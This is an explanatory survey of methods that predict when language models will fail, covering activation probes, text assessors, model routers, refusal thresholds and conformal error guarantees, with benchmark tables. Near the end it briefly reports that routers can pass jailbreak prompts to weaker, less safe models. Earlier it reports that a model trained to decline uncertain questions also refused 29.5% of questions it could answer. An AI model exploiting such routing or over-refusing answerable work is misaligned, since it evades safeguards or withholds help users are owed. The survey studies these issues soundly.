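They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models always picked the most probable next token, so each model had one fixed answer to each question. None of the questions were multiple choice, because a model could get those right by guessing. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model. Predictions from early layers were poor, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network.

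They then calculated w from other trivia questions and tried it on five further datasets without retraining. Three of these ask which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The fourth has one-step sums such as 531 times 955, and the fifth is GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained an assessor on embeddings of the same trivia questions and asked each model to state its confidence. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

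| Test questions | Probe | Text-based assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| One-step sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor scored slightly higher than the probe on trivia, but its performance dropped far more on new subjects. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, scored 0.83 to 0.90 on trivia and beat the probe for every model. It did worse than the simpler assessor on cities, birth years and medals for every model. Both assessors had probably learned which trivia topics the models were bad at, while the activations contained information that carried over better from one factual subject to another.

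There were exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC on the sums than its probe did (0.913 versus 0.835), and the assessor beat the probe on medals for one Qwen model.

The probe's ordering of questions also carried over to a new subject better than its cut-off between predicted success and failure. For Ministral 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but with a cut-off chosen on trivia, its accuracy on city questions was 50% (apparently weighting successes and failures equally). The cut-off must have put nearly all the city questions on the same side. A probe trained on city questions was right 77% of the time. Moving a probe to a new subject therefore requires at least a few graded answers from that subject to reset the cut-off.

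Training takes little data. About 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Calculating the direction takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor, so nearly all the computation goes into running the model on the questions.

Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pushed them to give an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as failures. These questions scored lower than the ones the models tried to answer and got wrong, so the direction seems to track something like confidence. For Mistral 7B, high scores went to questions about famous people, whether or not the model had the year right. The correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who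 was born in 1882.

### Training within mathematics and code

The trivia direction was nearly useless on GSM8K, and more training data didn't help. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K rather than for trivia raised the AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68. The directions calculated from the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, so no single direction seems to represent success at everything.

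Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) showed a similar split when trained only on trivia. It ranked arithmetic problems well but GSM8K's word problems poorly. It may have done well on arithmetic because sums with small numbers are both common in text and easy.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics itself. They used logistic regression and searched for the best layer and the best of the prompt's last few tokens. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

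On MATH, a set of competition problems, probes trained on other MATH problems had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 across seven combinations of model and reasoning setting. On GSM8K, probes trained on GSM8K had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77. For five of these combinations on MATH, word statistics alone gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the probes. The wording of a problem therefore contains much of the predictive information, but the activations add to it.

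The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since the probes that fail on word problems were trained on trivia and those that work on mathematics were trained on mathematics. Probes also transfer somewhat between mathematics datasets. Those trained on MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K in six of the seven combinations. GPT-OSS-20B probes trained on GSM8K reached only 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH, so MATH, the harder and more varied dataset, was better to train on.

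The studies also used GSM8K differently. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked the models to answer each problem without written working, and the models got only 11% to 44% right. The models in the later study wrote out their reasoning, and one with 7 billion parameters solved 94.5%. Success on the first task depends on how much arithmetic a model can do in a single step, while success on the second depends on whether it makes a mistake somewhere in a long solution. A trivia probe seems likely to fail on the second task too, but no result shows this.

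Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe to predict whether at least one of a model's five programs would pass the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The probe's AUROC was about 0.9 for two small coding models that solved about 15% of the problems, but only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved over three-quarters. Predictions from word statistics had an AUROC nearly as high as the probe's for the small coding models (0.84 to 0.86) and slightly higher for a small reasoning model.

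*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether a probe predicts success merely by measuring prompt length, since longer prompts may describe harder tasks. The probe was trained on activations from Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks at the first attempt. It had an AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco then used linear regression to remove the part of each activation that prompt length predicted. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.842, so it wasn't merely measuring length.

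Difficulty is a stronger rival explanation, and Di Cicco doesn't control for it. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers. If each tier had the same number of tasks, and a model solved 90% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, a predictor given only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.89. A probe could reach 0.88 by detecting how hard problems are in general, without any information about this particular model.

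### Human difficulty and the effect of reasoning

On the school competition problems with student results, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe to predict how hard each problem was for students and another to predict the model's success rate. Predicted and actual values had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Word statistics alone reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of it can be predicted from a problem's wording.

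The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rates are noisy because they came from five answers per problem, whereas the students' ratings rest on a great many students. Noise can't explain everything, though. The Qwen models gave 50 answers per problem, and their correlation was still only 0.64.

More reasoning appeared to make success harder to predict. As GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But that average covers three datasets, and the fall differs greatly between them:

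| Problems | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| School competition problems (not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.691 |

AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, has 30 problems. At the high setting the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe scored two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The same two failures explain why a small neural network, with an average of 0.76, seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The network scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

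The drop on the school competition problems is the best evidence that reasoning weakens the probe, because the test included 2,975 such problems. The drop is plausible because a longer solution means that more happens after the activations the probe uses. There was no drop on MATH, so testers should measure the effect for each kind of task.

The models also wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when the models nearly always solved them. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor sign that a problem is hard for that model.

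### What routing by probe saved

The probes were accurate enough to help choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a pool of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. Each had its own probe. For every problem, the router picked the option with the highest value of

predicted success − λ · cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting solved 92.0% of the problems for $40. The router solved 92.1% for about $12.60, a saving of nearly 70%.

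GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting solved 91.4% of the problems for $11.78, so using that setting for everything would have saved about as much as the router did and lost less than one percentage point. The router had a clearer advantage at its highest accuracy, where it solved 93.1% for about $26. No single model solved that many at any price. With perfect predictions, the router would have solved 95.7% for $6.44.

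On GSM8K, the router matched Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 94.5% accuracy but cost slightly more than that model alone. On the 30 AIME problems, it matched the best model's accuracy at about a third less cost. Routing thus helped most where the models differed in ability and the problems differed in difficulty. Each model in the pool has to process every prompt to supply its activations, but this takes little compute compared with generating long solutions.

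### Reading after the answer has begun

A probe can also use activations from after the model has started to write. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on activations at the first output token for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the forests predicted correctness with an average accuracy of about 74%. They beat a baseline of always predicting the more common outcome by 5 to 22 percentage points. The confidence that the models stated before answering beat that baseline by at most 7 points, and did not beat it for two of the models.

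With a short factual question, though, the first token may already be part of the answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia commits to a wrong answer when it starts to write "Sydney". Compared with a reading at the end of the prompt, Liu and colleagues' result is therefore closer to checking an answer.

When a model reasons at length, a probe can make its prediction after the reasoning has begun but before the model answers. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens.

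An audit in the same paper shows why that condition matters. An earlier version of the test read all the text up to a line headed "final answer", on the assumption that the answer came after it. In 56% of the responses, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe could succeed by recognising an answer already in the text.

Probing after the model starts writing also allows a test that controls for the prompt's difficulty. Two attempts at the same prompt have identical activations before the first output token, so a pre-generation probe must give them the same score. After 48 tokens, the attempts have diverged, so their scores can differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed, and the probe gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few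 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be between about 63% and 83%, but it is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Across different questions, difficulty explained much more. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, simple features of the question combined with token probabilities predicted success about as well as the activations did. The language model that read only the visible text matched the probe within questions too. Someone without access to the activations could therefore get much of this information from the reasoning, if the provider shows it. On GSM8K, whose questions this model nearly always answers correctly, the within-question test was inconclusive.

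### Self-knowledge, difficulty or familiarity

A probe could achieve a good AUROC by detecting the subject of a question, how hard the question is for any model, or how familiar its names are. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that a model has knowledge of its own abilities.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts Llama-3-8B's success. They trained a classifier on the output of a text embedder with only 22.7 million parameters, far too small to store most of the answers. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

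On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the text classifier scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888. When the researchers tested both on domains absent from training, the text classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. Removing the shortcut this way lowered the probe's score but widened its lead over the text classifier from 0.062 to 0.127. On the same unseen domains, the probability of the first answer token scored 0.731 when the prompt told the model to answer in one word, so a single number from the output layer can outperform a probe with thousands of inputs when the subject is new.

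Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over a tiny embedder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This may overstate that awareness, because a large model could recognise features of a question that the embedder misses. A fairer comparison would replace the embedder with another model of similar size.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained probes on either Llama's activations or Gemma's. Another model's activations worked as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models predicted another model's results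 about as well as their own.

The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that learns when Gemma succeeds will therefore usually be right about Llama too, which could hide any information found only in Llama's activations. To uncover it, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. A model's own activations now had a small but fairly consistent advantage on factual questions, from the early-to-middle layers onwards, but none on mathematical ones.

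The factual advantage is too small to be very useful in practice. The published differences imply AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for a model's own activations on these disputed questions, even at the best layer. An advantage on factual questions makes sense if models differ in which facts they have stored but tend to fail on the same kinds of mathematical problem. Probes seem to use some information specific to the individual model, but most of their success on ordinary tests comes from information that other models share.

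Familiarity explains much of what remains on factual questions, but a model can also be wrong about a familiar person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual error. Asked where a little-known person was born, a model may name a plausible city that has nothing to do with that person. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago" because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as driven by an association if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

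For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activations had an AUROC of 0.93 at separating correct answers from errors made without a strong association, but only 0.69 for errors that came from an association. For a Mistral model, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87 and 0.48 for Llama. Like a popularity measure, the probe thus mostly detects whether the model has any stored information about the subject, not whether that information leads to the right answer.

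An overall score can hide this. Of Llama's errors, 84% were of the first kind, so AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 would average about 0.89. But the share of errors caused by associations rose from about 1% on the least-viewed subjects to nearly 30% on the most-viewed. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so a probe tested mainly on obscure facts may miss many of the errors users encounter.

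Training the model to refuse has the same limit. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced errors without a strong association, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on errors with a strong association instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Their tests used short factual completions, so the difference between the two kinds of error may not apply to reasoning or long answers.

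A probe can help a system decide whether to accept or refuse a prompt even if it detects only that the subject is familiar or the problem is easy, because both make success more likely. Detecting the model's self-knowledge matters more when a system chooses between two similar models, because a problem being hard for both doesn't predict which one will succeed where the other fails.

### Access to the weights

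Only someone with access to a model's weights can record its activations. A developer can do this for its own models, and anyone can do it for an open model, but people who use a closed model through an online service normally get only its text and perhaps some token probabilities. The probes described here were trained on activations from models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method works on the largest models.

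Because another model's activations often work nearly as well, a user may be able to get around the first problem by collecting a closed model's graded answers, running an open model on the same prompts, and training a probe on the open model's activations. This probe would be an assessor that uses the open model to represent the text. Ashuach and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so we can't assume that a small open model's activations would predict which prompts a much stronger closed model gets wrong.

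A probe is also specific to the network it was trained on, because another model may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, each one can represent something else. A probe may still work after small changes to the model. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes that rank finished answers worked on closely related versions of the same model without retraining. After a larger update, the tester would have to grade a new set of answers and train the probe again.

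## Comparing predictors and deciding which prompts to accept

Demand ratings, assessors, stated confidence and probes all give a number for each prompt, so a tester can compare them directly. A fair comparison uses the same prompts and the same model at the same settings, because the highest achievable AUROC depends on all of these. Even then, the choice of prompts can affect the result more than the choice of predictor.

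### The mixed-benchmark trap

Suppose a tester mixes 1,000 questions from an easy benchmark, on which a model is 90% accurate, with 1,000 from a hard one, on which it is 10% accurate. A predictor that only recognises the benchmark scores every question in the easy one 0.9 and every question in the hard one 0.1. A random success comes from the easy benchmark 90% of the time, and a random failure comes from the hard one 90% of the time. The success therefore has the higher score in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, which makes the AUROC 0.90. Within either benchmark the AUROC is 0.5, because every question has the same score.

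A formula from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows where the 0.90 comes from:

pooled AUROC = λ · within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-group AUROC

The pooled AUROC covers all the prompts, and λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both prompts come from the same group. In the example, 180,000 of the million pairs contain two questions from the same benchmark, so λ is 0.18. The other 820,000 pairs contain one question from the easy benchmark and one from the hard benchmark, and the predictor orders 810,000 of them correctly. This mixed test therefore mostly measures the between-group part, whereas a test on one benchmark measures only the within-group part.

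Mixing benchmarks can also make a good predictor look bad. If a predictor ranked the questions perfectly within each benchmark but scored every question from the hard benchmark above every question from the easy one, its pooled AUROC would be 0.19. Something like this could happen when a tester trains a separate predictor for each benchmark and the predictors' scores are on different scales.

Bulut applied the formula to repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems. A close reconstruction of a published probe, which uses the model's activations four tokens into its reasoning, had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern in software tasks. There, a predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has a pooled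 AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC within a task is 0.5 because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

The right way to group the results depends on the decision. A system that must accept or refuse a prompt before the model answers can use the prompt's difficulty well. Even recognising the benchmark would help a service that received both kinds of question in equal numbers. But someone who wants help with contracts needs to know which contract questions the model will get wrong, and a pooled score across law, chemistry and trivia doesn't measure that. Testers should therefore report the AUROC within each benchmark or subject, along with the score of a baseline that uses only the prompt's group. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) averages the AUROCs of four test sets for this reason and reports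 the pooled result in an appendix.

A small lead also needs a confidence interval. Bulut added 15 measurements from the start of the model's reasoning to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity. On 17 problems kept for the final test, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The interval should be for the difference between the predictors' scores on the same prompts, since an unusually hard set of prompts can raise or lower both scores together.

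### How many prompts a system can keep

AUROC gives every pair of prompts equal weight, but a system that refuses doubtful prompts needs to be right only on those it accepts. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built the *PredictaBoard* benchmark around this requirement. They tested 41 language models with 12 assessors each, 492 combinations in all. The assessors were simple classifiers that used numerical encodings of the prompt's text. The researchers trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, then tested them on another part and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that served as out-of-distribution data.

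Suppose an assessor ranks ten prompts from most to least promising, and the model fails on the fifth, eighth and tenth. The system can improve its accuracy by refusing prompts from the bottom of the ranking:

| Prompts kept | Share refused | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 7 | 70% |
| 9 | 10% | 7 | 78% |
| 8 | 20% | 6 | 75% |
| 7 | 30% | 6 | 86% |
| 6 | 40% | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | 80% |
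| 4 | 60% | 4 | 100% |

The accuracy-rejection curve plots the last column against the second. The predictably valid region is the largest share of prompts that the system can keep while its accuracy stays at or above a chosen minimum. Here it is 70% of prompts for a minimum accuracy of 80%, and 40% for a minimum of 90%. The curve can dip, as it does when the system refuses the ninth prompt, which the model would have answered correctly.

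Most of the assessors barely beat chance, and a few had AUROCs close to 0.7. With a minimum accuracy of 80%, the best combinations could still accept many prompts. At 90% they could accept far fewer, and above 95% almost none. The share of prompts accepted was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, where different combinations performed best, so the best assessor on familiar questions was not necessarily the best on new ones.

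A simple calculation shows why the region shrinks so quickly. Take a model that is 70% accurate, and assume that the scores of its successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of prompts it can keep is then:

| Minimum accuracy | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.84 | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82% | 88% |
| 90% | 13% | 53% | 78% |
| 95% | 1% | 30% | 74% |

ADeLe's demand ratings achieved an AUROC of about 0.84 on familiar tasks. Raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84 helps a little at the lowest standard and far more at the highest. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, so the 1% and 30% are only illustrative.

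The last column doesn't depend on that assumption. A perfect predictor keeps every correct answer and refuses only errors, so the largest share of answers it can keep is the model's accuracy divided by the minimum accuracy. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate the minimum share of inputs a system must refuse. On a task of finding names in text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24%. To reduce that to 10%, it must refuse at least 15.6% of inputs, however good its predictor is. A 3-billion-parameter model with an average error of 42% must refuse at least 35.6%.

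The predictably valid region measures a model and its assessor together. For a model with 85% accuracy, the region covers 100% of prompts at the 80% standard even without an assessor, and the best combinations in PredictaBoard consistently included accurate models. The measure is useful for choosing a complete system, but a comparison of assessors should hold the model fixed.

PredictaBoard's project page invites other researchers to improve on the baselines but shows only the original results. One later benchmark, *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to 11 kinds of long answer, which graders score on several qualities instead of marking right or wrong. A predictor must give both a single estimate and a range for each score, and as few as 16 training examples were enough for useful predictions. But the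 predictors can use the model's answer, so the results don't show how well anyone can predict a long answer's quality from the prompt alone.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A minimum accuracy such as 90% should come from the consequences of being right and wrong. The penalty formula of Kalai and colleagues, turned round, converts those consequences into a threshold. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a refusal scores 0, a prompt with success probability p has an expected score of p − c · (1 − p), which is above zero when

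p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is right is above 0.9. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* traces the underlying refusal rule to Chow (1970).

Refusing often has a downside too, because a person then has to do the work or go without an answer. If a refusal loses r points, the threshold becomes (c − r)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and r = 1, the system should answer whenever p is above 0.8.

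The rule applies to each prompt separately, while the predictably valid region depends on average accuracy, so the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of success on each of 50 prompts and an 84% chance on each of 50 others. Its average accuracy is 91%, so all 100 prompts fit within the region when the minimum accuracy is 90%. But with c = 9, each prompt in the weaker half has an expected score of −0.6. Answering everything earns about 10 points, while answering only the stronger half earns 40. When the penalty for a wrong answer is known, the system should use the threshold for single prompts.

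That requires calibrated probabilities. If a predictor gives 0.92 for prompts on which the model succeeds only 70% of the time, the system accepts them and loses an average of 2 points on each. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues found in stated forecasts would cause losses like these unless someone corrected it first.

### Choosing between models

With several models available, the system can subtract each one's price from its expected score and choose the highest, much as the probe-guided router of Lugoloobi and colleagues did. If every result is below zero, it refuses. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one costs $1, and the small and large models charge 1 and 5 cents per prompt:

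| Prompt | Small model's chance | Large model's chance | Small model's value | Large model's value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 98% | $0.93 | $0.91 | Small model |
| Medium | 90% | 96% | $0.79 | $0.87 | Large model |
| Hard | 30% | 45% | −$0.41 | −$0.15 | Refuse |

The large model is worth its extra 4 cents only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Routing can therefore require very precise predictions. Even ADeLe's well-calibrated predictor was off by an average of 3.7 points on new benchmarks.

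*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. In one test, routers chose between 13 leading models at different prices, the best of which was GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy while spending up to 31.7% less. Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for every prompt. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different pool of models that the researchers couldn't change.

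The other test used 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters and ignored price. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, quote these average accuracies from it:

| Method of choosing a model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that answers correctly, if there is one, in hindsight | 91.6% |

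The best router did slightly worse than a rule that uses only the dataset each question comes from. As in the mixed-benchmark trap described earlier, a router can beat the best single model by recognising mathematics and code, even if it cannot predict which mathematics problems a model will fail. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the routers' text embeddings with much weaker ones made little difference, and two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer.

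Shihab and colleagues compared routers with the best single model for each benchmark, which removed most of the benefit a router gets from recognising the dataset. With eight small models and four benchmarks, these best fixed models averaged 69.9%. The prompt-based routers scored between 69.3% and 71.9%, and choosing the best model for each prompt with perfect hindsight scored 92.0%. After allowing for the number of methods tried, they could not show that the best of the 11 policies in their main statistical test beat the best fixed model on any benchmark.

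Perfect hindsight is also an unrealistic standard, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one will be right 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), and no router could know in advance which one. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) makes the related point that "Headroom is a ceiling, not a promise of learnable routing", and proposes checking whether a set of models and questions offers a real routing problem before comparing routers on it.

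Companies have nonetheless deployed routers widely. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. OpenAI later withdrew the router for users on the free and $5 plans, who then got a fast, cheap model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

Cloudflare's Auto Router, released in public beta in October 2026, rates each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. If a task costs 30 cents with Opus, the router saves 20 cents but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so it loses money whenever success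 is worth over $2 more than failure. That is almost certainly the case for an hour of a programmer's work, but probably not for tagging a photo.

### What a test can guarantee

A tester can also measure the error rate among accepted prompts directly, without trusting the predicted probabilities. Suppose the true error rate is 1%. The chance that n randomly chosen accepted prompts produce no errors is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. If about 300 accepted prompts produce no errors, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. (The Wilson interval needed 381 for the same limit because it is two-sided.) Stricter limits quickly become expensive to check:

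| Error limit | Accepted prompts needed, with no errors | Prompts to collect if the system accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |

A single error raises the number of prompts needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Four correct answers out of four, as in the ten-prompt example, are far too few to support a claim of 90% accuracy.

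The tester must fix the threshold before this check. If someone tries many thresholds on the same prompts and keeps the passing one that accepts the most prompts, that threshold may have passed by luck. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the prompts and check it on the other half. Learn then Test, one of the methods compared in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), instead corrects for the number of thresholds tried.

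Conformal prediction methods offer similar guarantees, but exactly what they guarantee varies. For a multiple-choice question, a conformal method can return a set of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. But when the set has only one option, that option can be right less than 90% of the time. For example, if half the questions get a single option that is right 80% of the time, and the other half get all four options, the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time overall.

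Other conformal methods control the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate that matters for a system that can refuse to answer. Some of these methods limit only the average error rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the threshold from one calibration may let through more errors than the limit. Others, like the 300-prompt test, keep the chance of exceeding the limit below a stated level. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes this second approach and accepts as many answers as it can while an upper estimate of their error rate stays under the limit. Sometimes no threshold meets a strict limit, mainly when the model makes many errors or the predictor doesn't separate them well from correct answers. PredictaBoard's region nearly vanished at high standards for the same reasons.

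A system can meet a valid guarantee on its average error rate and still have a dangerously high error rate on one group of prompts. If 900 accepted prompts are ordinary questions with a 5% error rate, and 100 are hard ones with a 50% error rate, the overall rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that more data doesn't fix this, because the guarantee never applied to individual groups. The remedy is to check each important group separately, and each check needs about 300 accepted prompts of its own to support a 1% limit.

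### When the prompts or the model change

All of these guarantees assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same shuffled pool. New users can break this assumption even if the model and predictor stay the same. Suppose 95% of accepted prompts come from office workers, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% come from engineers, with an error rate of 10%. The overall error rate is just under 1%. If engineers later supply 40% of accepted prompts, the overall rate rises to 4.3%.

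A model update has a similar effect, because the 300 error-free answers came from the old model. The new model may be more accurate overall and still fail on some prompts that the predictor learned to accept. Changing the reasoning setting or adding a tool also requires another check. Shihab and colleagues recommend retesting both the models and the routing rule whenever the subject matter changes.

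Deliberately chosen prompts are worse than either, because they can turn a rare failure into a common one. If a system wrongly answers one accepted prompt in a thousand, an attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly, making the failure rate on the attacker's prompts 100% even though the original test was sound. Routers add another vulnerability. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) cites evidence that routers trained on people's preferences can send jailbreak attempts (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) to weaker and less safe models.

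Some methods adjust the threshold as results come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies the case in which an adversary may choose the prompts and the system gets only limited feedback. Keeping the error rate strictly within a set limit is generally impossible in this case, so the paper's goal is for the average excess over the limit to shrink towards zero over a long run. This still allows early errors, so it is of little help when a single error could be disastrous.

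For ordinary changes, regular checks work well. If the error rate has risen to 4.3%, a random sample of 300 accepted answers will contain about 13 errors, and the chance that it contains none is about two in a million. But someone has to grade the sample correctly, and users will already have seen the wrong answers. A system can reduce the number of wrong answers users see by refusing more prompts after each update until it passes a new check.

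### A weaker system that fails predictably

If the penalty for a wrong answer is high enough, a weaker model with a good predictor can be safer and more useful than a stronger model whose failures can't be predicted. Suppose the ten prompts in the earlier table are typical, and compare that model with one that is 78% accurate but whose predictor does no better than chance. With c = 9, the weaker system can answer the four prompts its predictor rates highest and score 4 points. The stronger system would lose 12 points on average if it answered all ten, and because its predictor can't identify better prompts, it does best to refuse them all. The stronger system scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the gain from a right one.

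Pacchiardi and colleagues use driving to illustrate how predicting failures can improve safety. Suppose one car fails on 1% of trips, with no warning. Another fails on 2%, but its predictor flags 10% of all trips in advance, including 95% of those that would fail. If the owner takes the train on flagged days, the second car fails on about 0.1% of the trips it makes, which makes it about nine times safer than the first. This benefit depends on having a safe alternative. In an emergency, or when the person who takes over is less competent than the machine, refusing a task can be more dangerous than attempting it.

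PredictaBoard also raises the objection that people may rely too much on such predictions. Unnoticed errors can then become more common even if the predictor works as intended. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and its users, who know this, catch nine errors in ten. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and unnoticed. If a predictor cuts the error rate among accepted answers to 3%, but users come to trust those answers and catch only one error in five, 2.4% of accepted answers are wrong and unnoticed.

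PredictaBoard's experiments involve no users, so they don't measure how large this effect is. Withholding predictions wouldn't remove the problem, because people make their own, and the study by Vafa and colleagues shows that those can mislead them too. A trial that measures how many errors get past users with and without the predictor would show whether it helps in a particular workplace, which the error rate among accepted prompts can't show by itself.
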